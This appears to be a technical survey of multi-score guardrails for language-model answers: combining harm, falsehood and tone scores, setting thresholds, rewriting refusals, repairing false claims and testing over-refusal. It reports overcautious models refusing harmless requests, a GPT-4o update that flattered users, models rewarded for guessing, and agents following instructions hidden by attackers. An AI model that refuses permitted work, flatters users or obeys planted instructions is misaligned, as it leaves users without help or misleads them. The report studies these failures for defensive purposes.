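Suppose an answer scores 0.90 for its use of evidence but has a 0.25 probability of being factually correct. If the evidence score depends strongly on factual correctness, the adjusted score is 0.90 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.36, so a well-presented false answer gets much less credit than in a simple sum.

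Lv and colleagues trained two models with this method, with a plain weighted sum, and with a strict version that removes all the credit when a required criterion fails. The average scores on three benchmarks were:

| Combination rule in training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| All-or-nothing dependence | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Partial dependence | 72.6 | 73.9 |

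The strict version did slightly worse than the plain sum, probably because a single mistake by the judge could remove all the credit for a good answer. This seems to conflict with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where all-or-nothing groups helped. But one of the three benchmarks was HealthBench, whose ordinary score rose in that study while the physicians' score collapsed. It would be useful to test partial dependence on the physicians' criteria. For a guardrail with noisy scorers, a partial reduction is probably better than an absolute rule, except for the most serious harms.

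### Thresholds with a budget

MultiRisk sets several thresholds at once. The operator ranks the scores by priority and assigns an intervention to each. The highest-priority score that crosses its threshold determines which intervention the guardrail applies. The operator also sets a budget for each intervention, which limits its average cost across all traffic.

Suppose every intervention costs 1, so that the budgets are simply shares of traffic: 2% for harm, 5% for falsehood and 3% for tone. With 1,000 sample answers, the method works as follows:

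1. Lower the harm threshold until it flags 19 answers.
2. Set those aside, and lower the falsehood threshold until it flags 49 of the remaining 981.
3. Lower the tone threshold until it flags 29 of the remaining 932.

The harm threshold flags 19 answers instead of 20 because the method assumes that the next, unseen answer will have the highest possible cost. It therefore checks that (19 + 1) / 1,001 is no more than 0.02. When costs vary between answers, the method also reduces some budgets slightly to allow for errors in the earlier thresholds. A simpler version, MultiRisk-Base, leaves out both precautions and has no guarantee.

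Joshi and colleagues prove that the average cost of each intervention on new traffic will stay within its budget if the sample and the new traffic are of the same kind, the costs have known limits, and some thresholds can meet the budgets. If the scores also vary continuously, the method uses almost all of each budget, and the unused part shrinks in proportion as the number of sample answers grows.

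#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits how often the guardrail intervenes, not how many harmful answers it lets through. It would hold even if the harm scores were random, because the method would still choose a threshold that flagged about 2% of answers. If 5% of answers were harmful, a harm budget of 2% would force even a perfect harm scorer to let through at least 3 harmful answers in every 100 answers. The conformal method for factual confidence instead limits the error rate among delivered answers.

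An operator can still use MultiRisk, for example, to promise that the guardrail will refuse no more than 2% of requests because of harm. To also limit the harm that the guardrail misses, the operator would need labelled answers and a separate test.

#### The experiment

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, with answers from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. They used 500 answers to set the thresholds and 500 to test them, and averaged the results over ten random splits. There were three scores, in this order:

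- the average of Llama Guard 3's probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm
- the average of its probabilities for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy violations
- the perplexity of the answer, as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

If any score crossed its threshold, the guardrail replaced the answer with "Sorry, I can't answer that." A separate model rated how unhelpful each original answer and each refusal was, and those ratings served as the penalties.

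Joshi and colleagues compared MultiRisk with Learn then Test, a more general method that tests possible thresholds and corrects for the number of tests. Learn then Test guarantees that all the budgets are met with high probability, whereas MultiRisk guarantees that they are met on average, so the researchers used a rule of thumb to make the budgets comparable. Both versions of MultiRisk stayed close to their budgets and had a lower final loss than Learn then Test. With 500 sample answers, the simpler version of MultiRisk performed almost identically to the version with the guarantee.

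MultiRisk's lower final cost reflects only the unhelpfulness of the original answers that the guardrail delivers. Replaced answers add nothing to it, so replacing more of them can only lower it. The budgets account for refusals instead. MultiRisk is less cautious than Learn then Test, so it can usually intervene more within the same limits. The results therefore show that MultiRisk uses its budgets efficiently, but not that users got safer or more accurate answers.

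Averaging the three harm probabilities hides a serious problem in one category. An answer with a 0.90 probability of encouraging self-harm and zero in the other two categories scores 0.30, lower than an answer with 0.40 in all three. The harm score also includes defamation, which usually involves a false statement, so it overlaps with any check on truth.

Perplexity is a poor substitute for a factual check. The OpenHalDet tests showed that it helps detect some errors, but it misses those the model makes confidently. A guardrail with a perplexity budget will act on unusual wording as well as on likely mistakes. An operator who wants to limit false claims could keep MultiRisk's method but replace perplexity with a calibrated probability that the answer's claims are false.

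### Learning the weights

An operator who can't say how much each kind of error matters may still be able to say which of two answers is better, and then fit the weights to many such judgments. Some scores may turn out to deserve almost no weight. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) combined three signals of growing risk in a conversation. With weights chosen by hand, the AUROC was 0.52, little better than guessing. A search for better weights raised it to 0.78, but the best combination gave 95% of the weight to one signal, 5% to another and none to the third. Before adding a scorer to a guardrail, it is therefore worth checking whether the combination outperforms the best single scorer.

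OpenAI's rule-based rewards are an early and well-documented example of learned weights. In 2024, Mu and colleagues wanted to train a model to refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They already had a reward model that scored helpfulness, but it couldn't distinguish a good refusal from an answer with forbidden content. They added a second reward in three steps:

1. They broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true.
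2. They generated four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them according to the policy.
3. They fitted a weight to each probability so that the total reward put the answers in the right order.

The total reward was

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where each φ is a probability from the first step, or from a group of such statements, and each w is its weight. The fitting penalised any pair in which the better answer didn't lead by at least 1 point. There were only about 20 weights for each type of response, so this took a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough. The quality of the scorer mattered more. The smallest language model judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

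Human evaluators then compared the trained model with two others. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

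The lead over the helpfulness-only model is small enough to be due to chance. It was larger in an automated test, at 94.4 to 92.1, but that test used some of the same scorers as the training. The advantage over the model trained on human ratings is clearer, but the combined score gives unsafe answers and needless refusals equal weight. An operator who considers unsafe answers far worse might still choose the model that gave none.

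A combination learned from human ratings can also go wrong. In a first attempt, the model refused every harmless request in the test set and got a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to the training examples, which included too few badly rated refusals of harmless requests for the reward model to learn that refusing could be a mistake. They corrected the data and trained again.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

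In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to how the company combined reward signals.

OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

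OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal has 60% of the total weight, and a new signal then takes 25% while the others keep their proportions. The main signal's share falls to 45%, although nobody chose to reduce it. If the new signal also rewards agreement, it shifts the balance from accuracy toward flattery both by weakening the main signal and by adding weight to agreement. A guardrail that averages its scores has the same weakness. If an operator adds a tone score that favors agreeable answers, the harm and falsehood scores lose influence unless the operator resets the weights and the threshold.

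The account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they may have caused the problem.

OpenAI weighed the evidence in a similar way when it decided to release the update. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly, and the company gave more weight to the positive results. OpenAI has since said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release even when other measures look good. In effect, a single serious fault can now stop a launch instead of being averaged with the other results.

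## Choosing what to do with a flagged answer

Once a guardrail has flagged an answer, it has to do something with it, and the right remedy depends on the fault:

| Fault | Usual remedy | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Answer the safe part, or refuse and offer an alternative | The safe part still gives away the method |
| Doubtful claim | Look for a source, then correct the claim, add a caution or abstain | The source is wrong or missing |
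| Bad tone | Rewrite the wording | The rewrite drops a fact |
| Conflicting scores | Pass the answer to a person | The user needs an answer sooner |

A person should review Draft B from the previous section, which gives accurate information about overdoses. Its factual score is good, but it has a 30% chance of doing harm, and removing the facts could also harm someone who has already taken too many tablets. The guardrail should show emergency contacts at once, because a reviewer may take several minutes. Review also takes a lot of staff time. If a service gives a million answers a day and sends 0.05% of them to reviewers, they get 500 a day, which take about 42 hours to review at five minutes each.

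Some systems choose a remedy based on the severity of the fault. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about university policy. It automatically corrects drafts with minor violations and rejects those with major ones. Severity is a sensible starting point, but a guardrail must also identify what is wrong with an answer to correct it.

### Why a single total can't choose the remedy

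Draft A, the friendly history of aspirin with doubtful dates, had an expected loss of 10.05. An answer whose only fault is a 10% chance of harm would have nearly the same expected loss, 10, but checking dates would not reduce that loss.

A guardrail can instead estimate how much each remedy would help. Suppose looking up draft A's dates would cut its probability of falsehood from 0.40 to 0.10. Its expected loss would fall to 4.05, or 5.05 if the delay adds a loss of 1. Softening the tone would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.05. If leaving the question unanswered has a loss of 8, refusing would be better than delivering the draft unchanged but worse than correcting it. These comparisons need the separate scores, because the total doesn't show which probability a remedy can reduce.

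### OpenAI's safe-completion training

The best-documented alternative to refusing outright is to train the answering model to give as much help as its safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. Earlier models had learned mainly to judge the request and then comply or refuse.

Judging the request works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. Yuan and colleagues asked the o3 model for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It gave a full calculation, but refused when they reworded the same request to sound more suspicious. Such requests are called dual-use because the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

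The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives the relevant policy with each request and chooses between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and refusing with a brief reason and safe alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe examples, and the new model learns from the rest without having the policy in front of it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the reward

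r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, through a clear refusal with useful alternatives. Here are some invented scores for answers to the pyrotechnics question:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with a few figures missing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
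| "Sorry, I can't help." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| No figures, but the relevant safety standards and a checklist for suppliers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the scores gives the full instructions a total of zero, but it still allows some trade-off between safety and helpfulness. If the last answer scored only 0.3 for helpfulness, the incomplete instructions would have a higher total than any safe answer. A guardrail that used this product to choose among drafts should therefore also set a minimum safety score.

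OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The new test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is allowed. The model should still refuse to give even general information if the user states a clear intention to do harm.

#### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, meant to differ only in the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those two models differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers for safety and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

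In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer. Safety stayed about level on benign and malicious requests, with a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. Between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

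The large gain on malicious requests partly reflects how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, so a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively. This helps some users, but it doesn't mean the model did more of what they asked.

Human reviewers gave similar results on 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They applied their own idea of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

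| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

On 620 requests related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these requests, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

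#### Later tests

High-level answers can be less safe than they look. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models. On the dual-use versions, 58% of high-level answers that stayed on the original topic were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% of the answers were unsafe. Models may give vague answers to the most dangerous requests, so the comparison doesn't prove that vagueness is useless. It is still a good reason for a guardrail to check a partial answer as strictly as a full one.

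GPT-5.4 had the best overall score for safe, helpful answers, but it often gave unsafe detail on requests that it could recognise as risky. When Uppaal and colleagues showed it those requests again and asked how to respond, it usually chose a limited answer or a refusal. A separate check on the answer might catch some of these failures. Safety also varied with small changes in wording, and across all the models, only 53% of dual-use requests got safe answers to all five phrasings.

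Safe completion also seems harder when a request includes an image. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 models had the highest rate of safe completions among the vision-language models tested, but averaged only 7.9%.

Campaigners tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 120 prompts, focusing on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, according to Booth (2025), *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*. This is weak evidence against safe-completion training, because the difference could be due to chance and the two models differ in much more than that training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that an update on October 3, 2025 reduced unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65–80%.

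#### What an outside guardrail can use

A guardrail doesn't train the answering model, so it can't make good partial answers more likely in the first draft. But it can offer the same three responses, and it can judge the answer instead of blocking every suspicious request. *Safe responses matter* (2026) tested a guardrail that uses the model's activations to judge its output, on models that handle images as well as text. The guardrail reduced over-refusal without making attack detection worse.

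### Replacing a bare refusal

A refusal is safer than dangerous instructions, but it may not help a user with a legitimate need. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, August 2026) presents a way to add constructive alternatives without retraining the model. The AltSteer method changes the model's activations while the model writes, so it needs access to the model's internals.

AltSteer first measures how closely the activations for a request match a "refusal direction", which is the average difference between harmful requests that the model refuses and those it answers. If the match is positive, AltSteer adds two vectors to the activations at each word. One pushes towards refusing. The other pushes towards explaining and offering an alternative, and comes from the difference between explained and bare refusals. Their strengths at token i are

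λ_refuse = a × (1 − √(i/T)) and λ_alternative = b × (1 + √(i/T)),

where a and b are the starting strengths and T is 512, the maximum length. For Llama 3.1, a is 1.5 and b is 1.0. By token 128, the push towards refusing has halved to 0.75 and the push towards an alternative has risen to 1.5. The answer therefore tends to open with a refusal and continue with something useful.

On four sets of harmful requests, AltSteer raised the share of Llama's answers that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. The share of alternatives that leaked harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because Llama also offered about three times as many alternatives, leaky ones rose from about 2% of all answers to about 13%. This could be a bad trade for a guardrail that treats harm as far worse than an unhelpful refusal. On Qwen2.5, which already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, AltSteer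 lowered the share of safe ones from 84.3% to 83.1%.

Kwon and colleagues also tried a simpler method that an outside guardrail could use. A rule detects short refusals with no constructive content, and a second call prompts the model to rewrite them using one related safety guideline. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which Llama 3.1 gave both a refusal and an alternative.

| Test set | Original model | AltSteer | Second-call rewrite |
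|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 34.1% | 62.1% | 64.8% |
| AdvBench | 12.9% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 16.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 13.0% | 81.0% | 87.0% |

The rewrite matched or outperformed AltSteer but averaged 1.6 model calls per request instead of one. This comparison doesn't count leaks, so a guardrail should score the rewritten refusal for harm before delivering it.

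### Repairing a false answer

To correct a false claim, a rewriter needs a description of the error. In Wildflare GuardRail, Han and colleagues' pipeline, the hallucination detector writes an explanation as well as a score. If an answer states that a band formed in 1988, for example, the explanation might be that the retrieved text gives 1962. A second model then uses the question, the retrieved text, the faulty answer and the explanation to write a new answer.

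In a test on 100 records, the repair model fixed 80.7% of the hallucinated answers, as judged by another company's hallucination detector. The sample is small, and the judge measured consistency with the supplied information, so the result is weak evidence of how well repair works when retrieval finds nothing useful. The detector that flags answers for repair was right on 78% of its own test examples. If it also caught 78% of false answers in live traffic, detection and repair together would fix about 63% of them.

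False alarms are a bigger worry because the repair model seems to have trained only on answers that were wrong, so it may "fix" a correct answer that the detector flags by mistake. In the worked example at the start of the report, a scorer flagged 90 faulty answers and 495 acceptable ones. Repairing 80.7% of the faulty answers would remove about 73 errors, but if the repair model spoiled more than about 15% of the acceptable ones, it would add more errors than it removed. An operator should therefore test the repair model on false alarms too, and let it return an answer unchanged.

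If the guardrail finds no reliable source, it shouldn't prompt a model to guess a correction. It can remove the claim if the rest of the answer is useful without it, label the claim as unverified if a mistake would do little damage, or decline to answer.

### Fix, score again and stop

A repair can introduce a new fault, so the guardrail has to score the new version on every criterion. A repair loop works as follows:

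1. Score the draft for harm, falsehood and tone, and list any facts or warnings that the final answer must contain.
2. Choose the most important fault, using the priority order from the previous section.
3. Send the rewriter the question, the draft, the sources, an explanation of the fault and the list of required points.
4. Score the new version on all the criteria and check it against the list.
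5. Deliver it if it passes. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.
6. After a set number of tries, refuse with an explanation or pass the answer to a person.

The list of required points matters because a rewrite can pass every scorer and still leave out the most important fact. The warfarin draft might go through the loop like this, again with invented scores:

| Version | Tone | Harm | Falsehood | Warns about ibuprofen? |
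|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| "Yes, ibuprofen is fine. Get well soon!" | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.75 | No |
| "No. Do you want to bleed to death?" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| "I'm sorry your knees hurt. Paracetamol may help." | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | No |
| "I'm sorry your knees hurt. Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor agrees, because it could cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer." | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |

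The third version is kind, harmless and true, but it leaves out the warning, so a user who already has ibuprofen at home might take it. The warmth studies found a related danger in training, and a rewriter told only to sound kinder may remove a warning because it sounds alarming. The rewrite would pass if only its tone were scored, but comparing it with the list catches the omission.

#### How many tries to allow

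Some evidence suggests that most repairs need only one try. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Before each action, a guard model directs the agent to proceed, revise its plan or refuse. The agent can revise up to three times. Of the 1,885 cases that needed a revision, 93.4% ended in a decision to proceed or refuse after one more round, and 2.5% reached the limit.

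In one test, revising an agent's flagged plans saved many tasks that blocking them would have lost. Attackers had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. With a guard model trained to give safety ratings, the agent completed 0.6% of the users' original tasks and followed the attacker in 4.2% of cases. With Sun and colleagues' model, which was trained to explain what to change, it completed 61.6% and followed the attacker in 6.1%. The test used plans rather than chat answers, but a flagged chat answer also often has a part worth keeping.

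A limit on rewrites also makes it less likely that a harmful answer will pass by chance. Suppose a rewriter never fixes a dangerous answer, and the harm scorer has a 10% chance of missing each new version. With three independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Real rewrites resemble one another, so the figure would usually be lower, but retrying until something passes still partly selects for answers the scorer misjudges. Using a different scorer for the final check would reduce this risk.

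Each rewrite also adds a delay. If writing and checking an answer takes 5.3 seconds, as in the earlier example, three full rewrites bring the total wait to about 21 seconds. The guardrail can save time by rewriting only the faulty sentence. It should still score the whole answer, because the new sentence may contradict the rest.

### When a caution helps

A caution is useful if it tells the user something they can act on. For example, Wildflare's link checker looks for web addresses in a finished answer, tests whether they are malicious or unreachable, and puts a warning at the top. A language model can't reliably do this as it writes, because it would have to warn about links it hasn't written yet. In a small test, the checker found every link and took about a second per answer, but it was right about which links were unsafe only 83% of the time.

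Adding "use responsibly" to instructions for a weapon leaves them just as useful to an attacker. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's questions, therefore fails an answer with harmful operational detail "with or without cosmetic caveats". Adding a caution doesn't fix the warfarin draft either. "Ibuprofen is fine, but ask your doctor if you're worried" still contains the false claim, and a user who isn't worried has no reason to ask. The caution might also lower the overstatement score and help the answer pass. A guardrail should therefore score the answer without the caution, and use cautions mainly for uncertain claims that would do little harm if wrong.

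### What to tell the user

Users strongly prefer partial help to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States judge 3,840 answers. Giving general information without actionable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participants played assigned roles and read prepared answers, so users with real problems might react differently.

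The partial answers in the study were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. This may be why people liked them, but it makes them risky for a guardrail to copy. Someone who asks about a drug and gets a vague answer may conclude that there is no danger. Zheng and colleagues also found that refusals with a reason did relatively well on transparency, so a partial answer marked as incomplete might keep much of the benefit.

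A guardrail should tell the user what kind of information it has left out, give a general reason and suggest a next step. For example, it could say, "I can explain how these drugs interact, but I've left out doses because they depend on your medical history. A pharmacist can check them." It can explain the omission without showing the scores or describing a dangerous detail. To help when it wrongly rejects a question as outside its scope, *Carolina Guide* searches for related material that it can discuss and offers rephrased questions that the user can click.

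The message to the user should also match the remedy. If the guardrail couldn't verify a claim, the message should state that instead of citing a safety policy. If a person is going to review the conversation, the message should say so and estimate how long the review will take. The assistant can silently rewrite a rude phrase that the user never saw. But if the user has already read that ibuprofen is safe, the assistant should say explicitly that this was wrong, because the user may take the tablets without seeing that the text has been replaced.

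## Testing refusals, helpfulness and accuracy together

A guardrail that refused every request would never deliver a harmful or false answer. It would pass any test that counted only bad answers, and nobody would use it. A useful test also counts the good answers that the guardrail takes away. The results belong side by side, because a poor system can do well on any one of them:

| Result | What it measures | How a poor system can do well |
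|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer | Refuse everything |
| Harmless requests refused | Share of acceptable requests that get no help | Answer everything |
| Questions answered | Share of factual questions that get any answer | Guess |
| Accuracy among answers | Share of delivered answers that are right | Answer only the easiest questions |
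| Correct answers delivered | Share of all questions that get a right answer | Guess whenever unsure |
| Tone | Share of replies, including refusals, with a tone fault | Give everyone the same bland reply |

If a system answers 80% of questions and 80% of its answers are right, users get correct answers to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of their questions. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show this.

An answer that fails to refuse a harmful request isn't always harmful. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports a human check of 300 answers, which found 44 answers to harmful requests that weren't effective refusals. Of those, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with leaked content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

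Refusals need a tone score too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that blocks even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. The scale is useful for quick comparisons, but it mixes tone with helpfulness, so a polite refusal and a rude one can get the same grade. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without a reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, which is usually more helpful but can turn into lecturing.

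### Building a test for over-refusal

An over-refusal test needs harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest pairs safe requests with unsafe ones of similar structure. One request in a pair might ask how to kill a frozen computer program, and the other how to kill a neighbour. OR-Bench collects harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, including one for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. Llama 3 8B refused that request.

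Other test sets grade requests by how harmful they are. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. The levels show where refusals begin, and the paraphrases show whether that point moves when only the wording changes.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on four benchmarks and measured both kinds of failure. These are five of the results on OR-Bench:

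| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. That is too few models to rule out a moderate link, but a high refusal rate clearly does not prove that a model is safe. Within a single system, changing a threshold reduces one failure and increases the other. Systems also vary in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is why Qwen could do well on both measures and Airavata badly on both. The two judge models that graded the answers agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harm, so the figures in the last column are less certain.

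Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten test sets to six recent commercial models and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, leaving little room for improvement. Failures still occur on harder sets such as OR-Bench-Hard, where the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

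The filter caused about three-quarters of the refusals, which the overall rate of 23.6% doesn't show. Retraining the model would do little to reduce those refusals, but changing the filter's threshold might. Testers can better tell what to adjust if they record whether each refusal came from the check on the request, the model or the check on the answer.

Specialised tests can give much higher refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses biology research prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them, including 91.7% of the benign ones. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. The figures for benign prompts come from only 12 questions, each asked five times. For some models, the refusal rate also varied greatly with the framing of the prompt. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of prompts in the basic version and 86.7% in another.

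These results are compatible with the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its weapons safeguard on production traffic. Few users ask about sensitive biology, so the overall refusal rate can be low even when the small group of researchers who do ask get almost no help.

### What a guardrail gains and loses by withholding answers

Withholding doubtful answers has a similar drawback. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 700 right. A guardrail withholds 200 of the answers, of which 140 are wrong and 60 are right.

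| | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers delivered | 1,000 | 800 |
| Right answers delivered | 700 | 640 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 300 | 160 |
| Accuracy among answers | 70% | 80% |

Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but users get 60 fewer correct answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Score each right answer as 1 point, each withheld answer as 0 and each wrong answer as −L, where L is the penalty:

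| Penalty for a wrong answer | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail | Withholding everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 700 | 640 | 0 |
| 1 | 400 | 480 | 0 |
| 3 | −200 | 160 | 0 |
| 9 | −2,000 | −800 | 0 |

The guardrail loses 60 points by withholding right answers and avoids losing 140 × L points by withholding wrong ones, where L is the penalty for each wrong answer. It therefore raises the total whenever L is above 60/140, or about 0.43. With a penalty of 3, the total rises from −200 to 160, while with no penalty it falls by 60.

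With a penalty of 9, delivering nothing would be better than using either system. The 800 answers that pass the guardrail are worth delivering as a group only if the penalty L is below 640/160 = 4. At higher penalties, the guardrail needs a higher threshold so that it delivers only the answers most likely to be right.

The penalty also determines where that threshold should be. If an answer has probability p of being right, delivering it has an expected score of

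p − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the guardrail should deliver an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This works only if the factual-confidence score is well calibrated.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models have no penalty for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare these tests to an exam in which a blank answer gets zero. A guess might be right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so a method that teaches a model to admit ignorance can appear to make the model worse.

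Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to facts that follow no pattern a model could learn, such as the birthday of a person who isn't famous. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model fresh from its initial training will invent such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if everything in the text is true. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers discourages abstaining.

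They propose stating the penalty in each question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the grading rule affects a simple check on answers. Four models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice. If a model judged its two answers consistent, the system delivered the first, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1, and the last column uses the same calculation as the 1,000-answer example.

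| Model | Right answers, before and after the check | Wrong answers, before and after the check | Penalty above which the check pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 0.3 |

The check lowered every model's score when only accuracy counted, but raised every model's score when the scoring included a penalty of only 1 point. Gemini's average score, for example, rose from 0.43 to 0.52 with the penalty.

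The models abstained more often when the questions stated a higher penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a system that answered nothing would have scored higher.

The experiment is good evidence that the grading rule can determine whether a useful check appears useful. It doesn't test whether training models under a new rule would make them hallucinate less, and, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. The same incentive can affect the team that runs a guardrail. If the team mainly measures the number of correct answers delivered, no guardrail that withholds answers will look like an improvement, because withholding can only lower that number or leave it unchanged.

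### Questions with no good answer

Some questions call for abstention however much the model knows. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, which covers six reasons why a question may have no good answer:

- it leaves out necessary information
- nobody knows the answer
- it assumes something false
- it is a matter of opinion
- it has several possible meanings
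- the answer has changed since the model's training.

The study used 8,220 prompts, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. The rest are there to catch models that abstain too readily.

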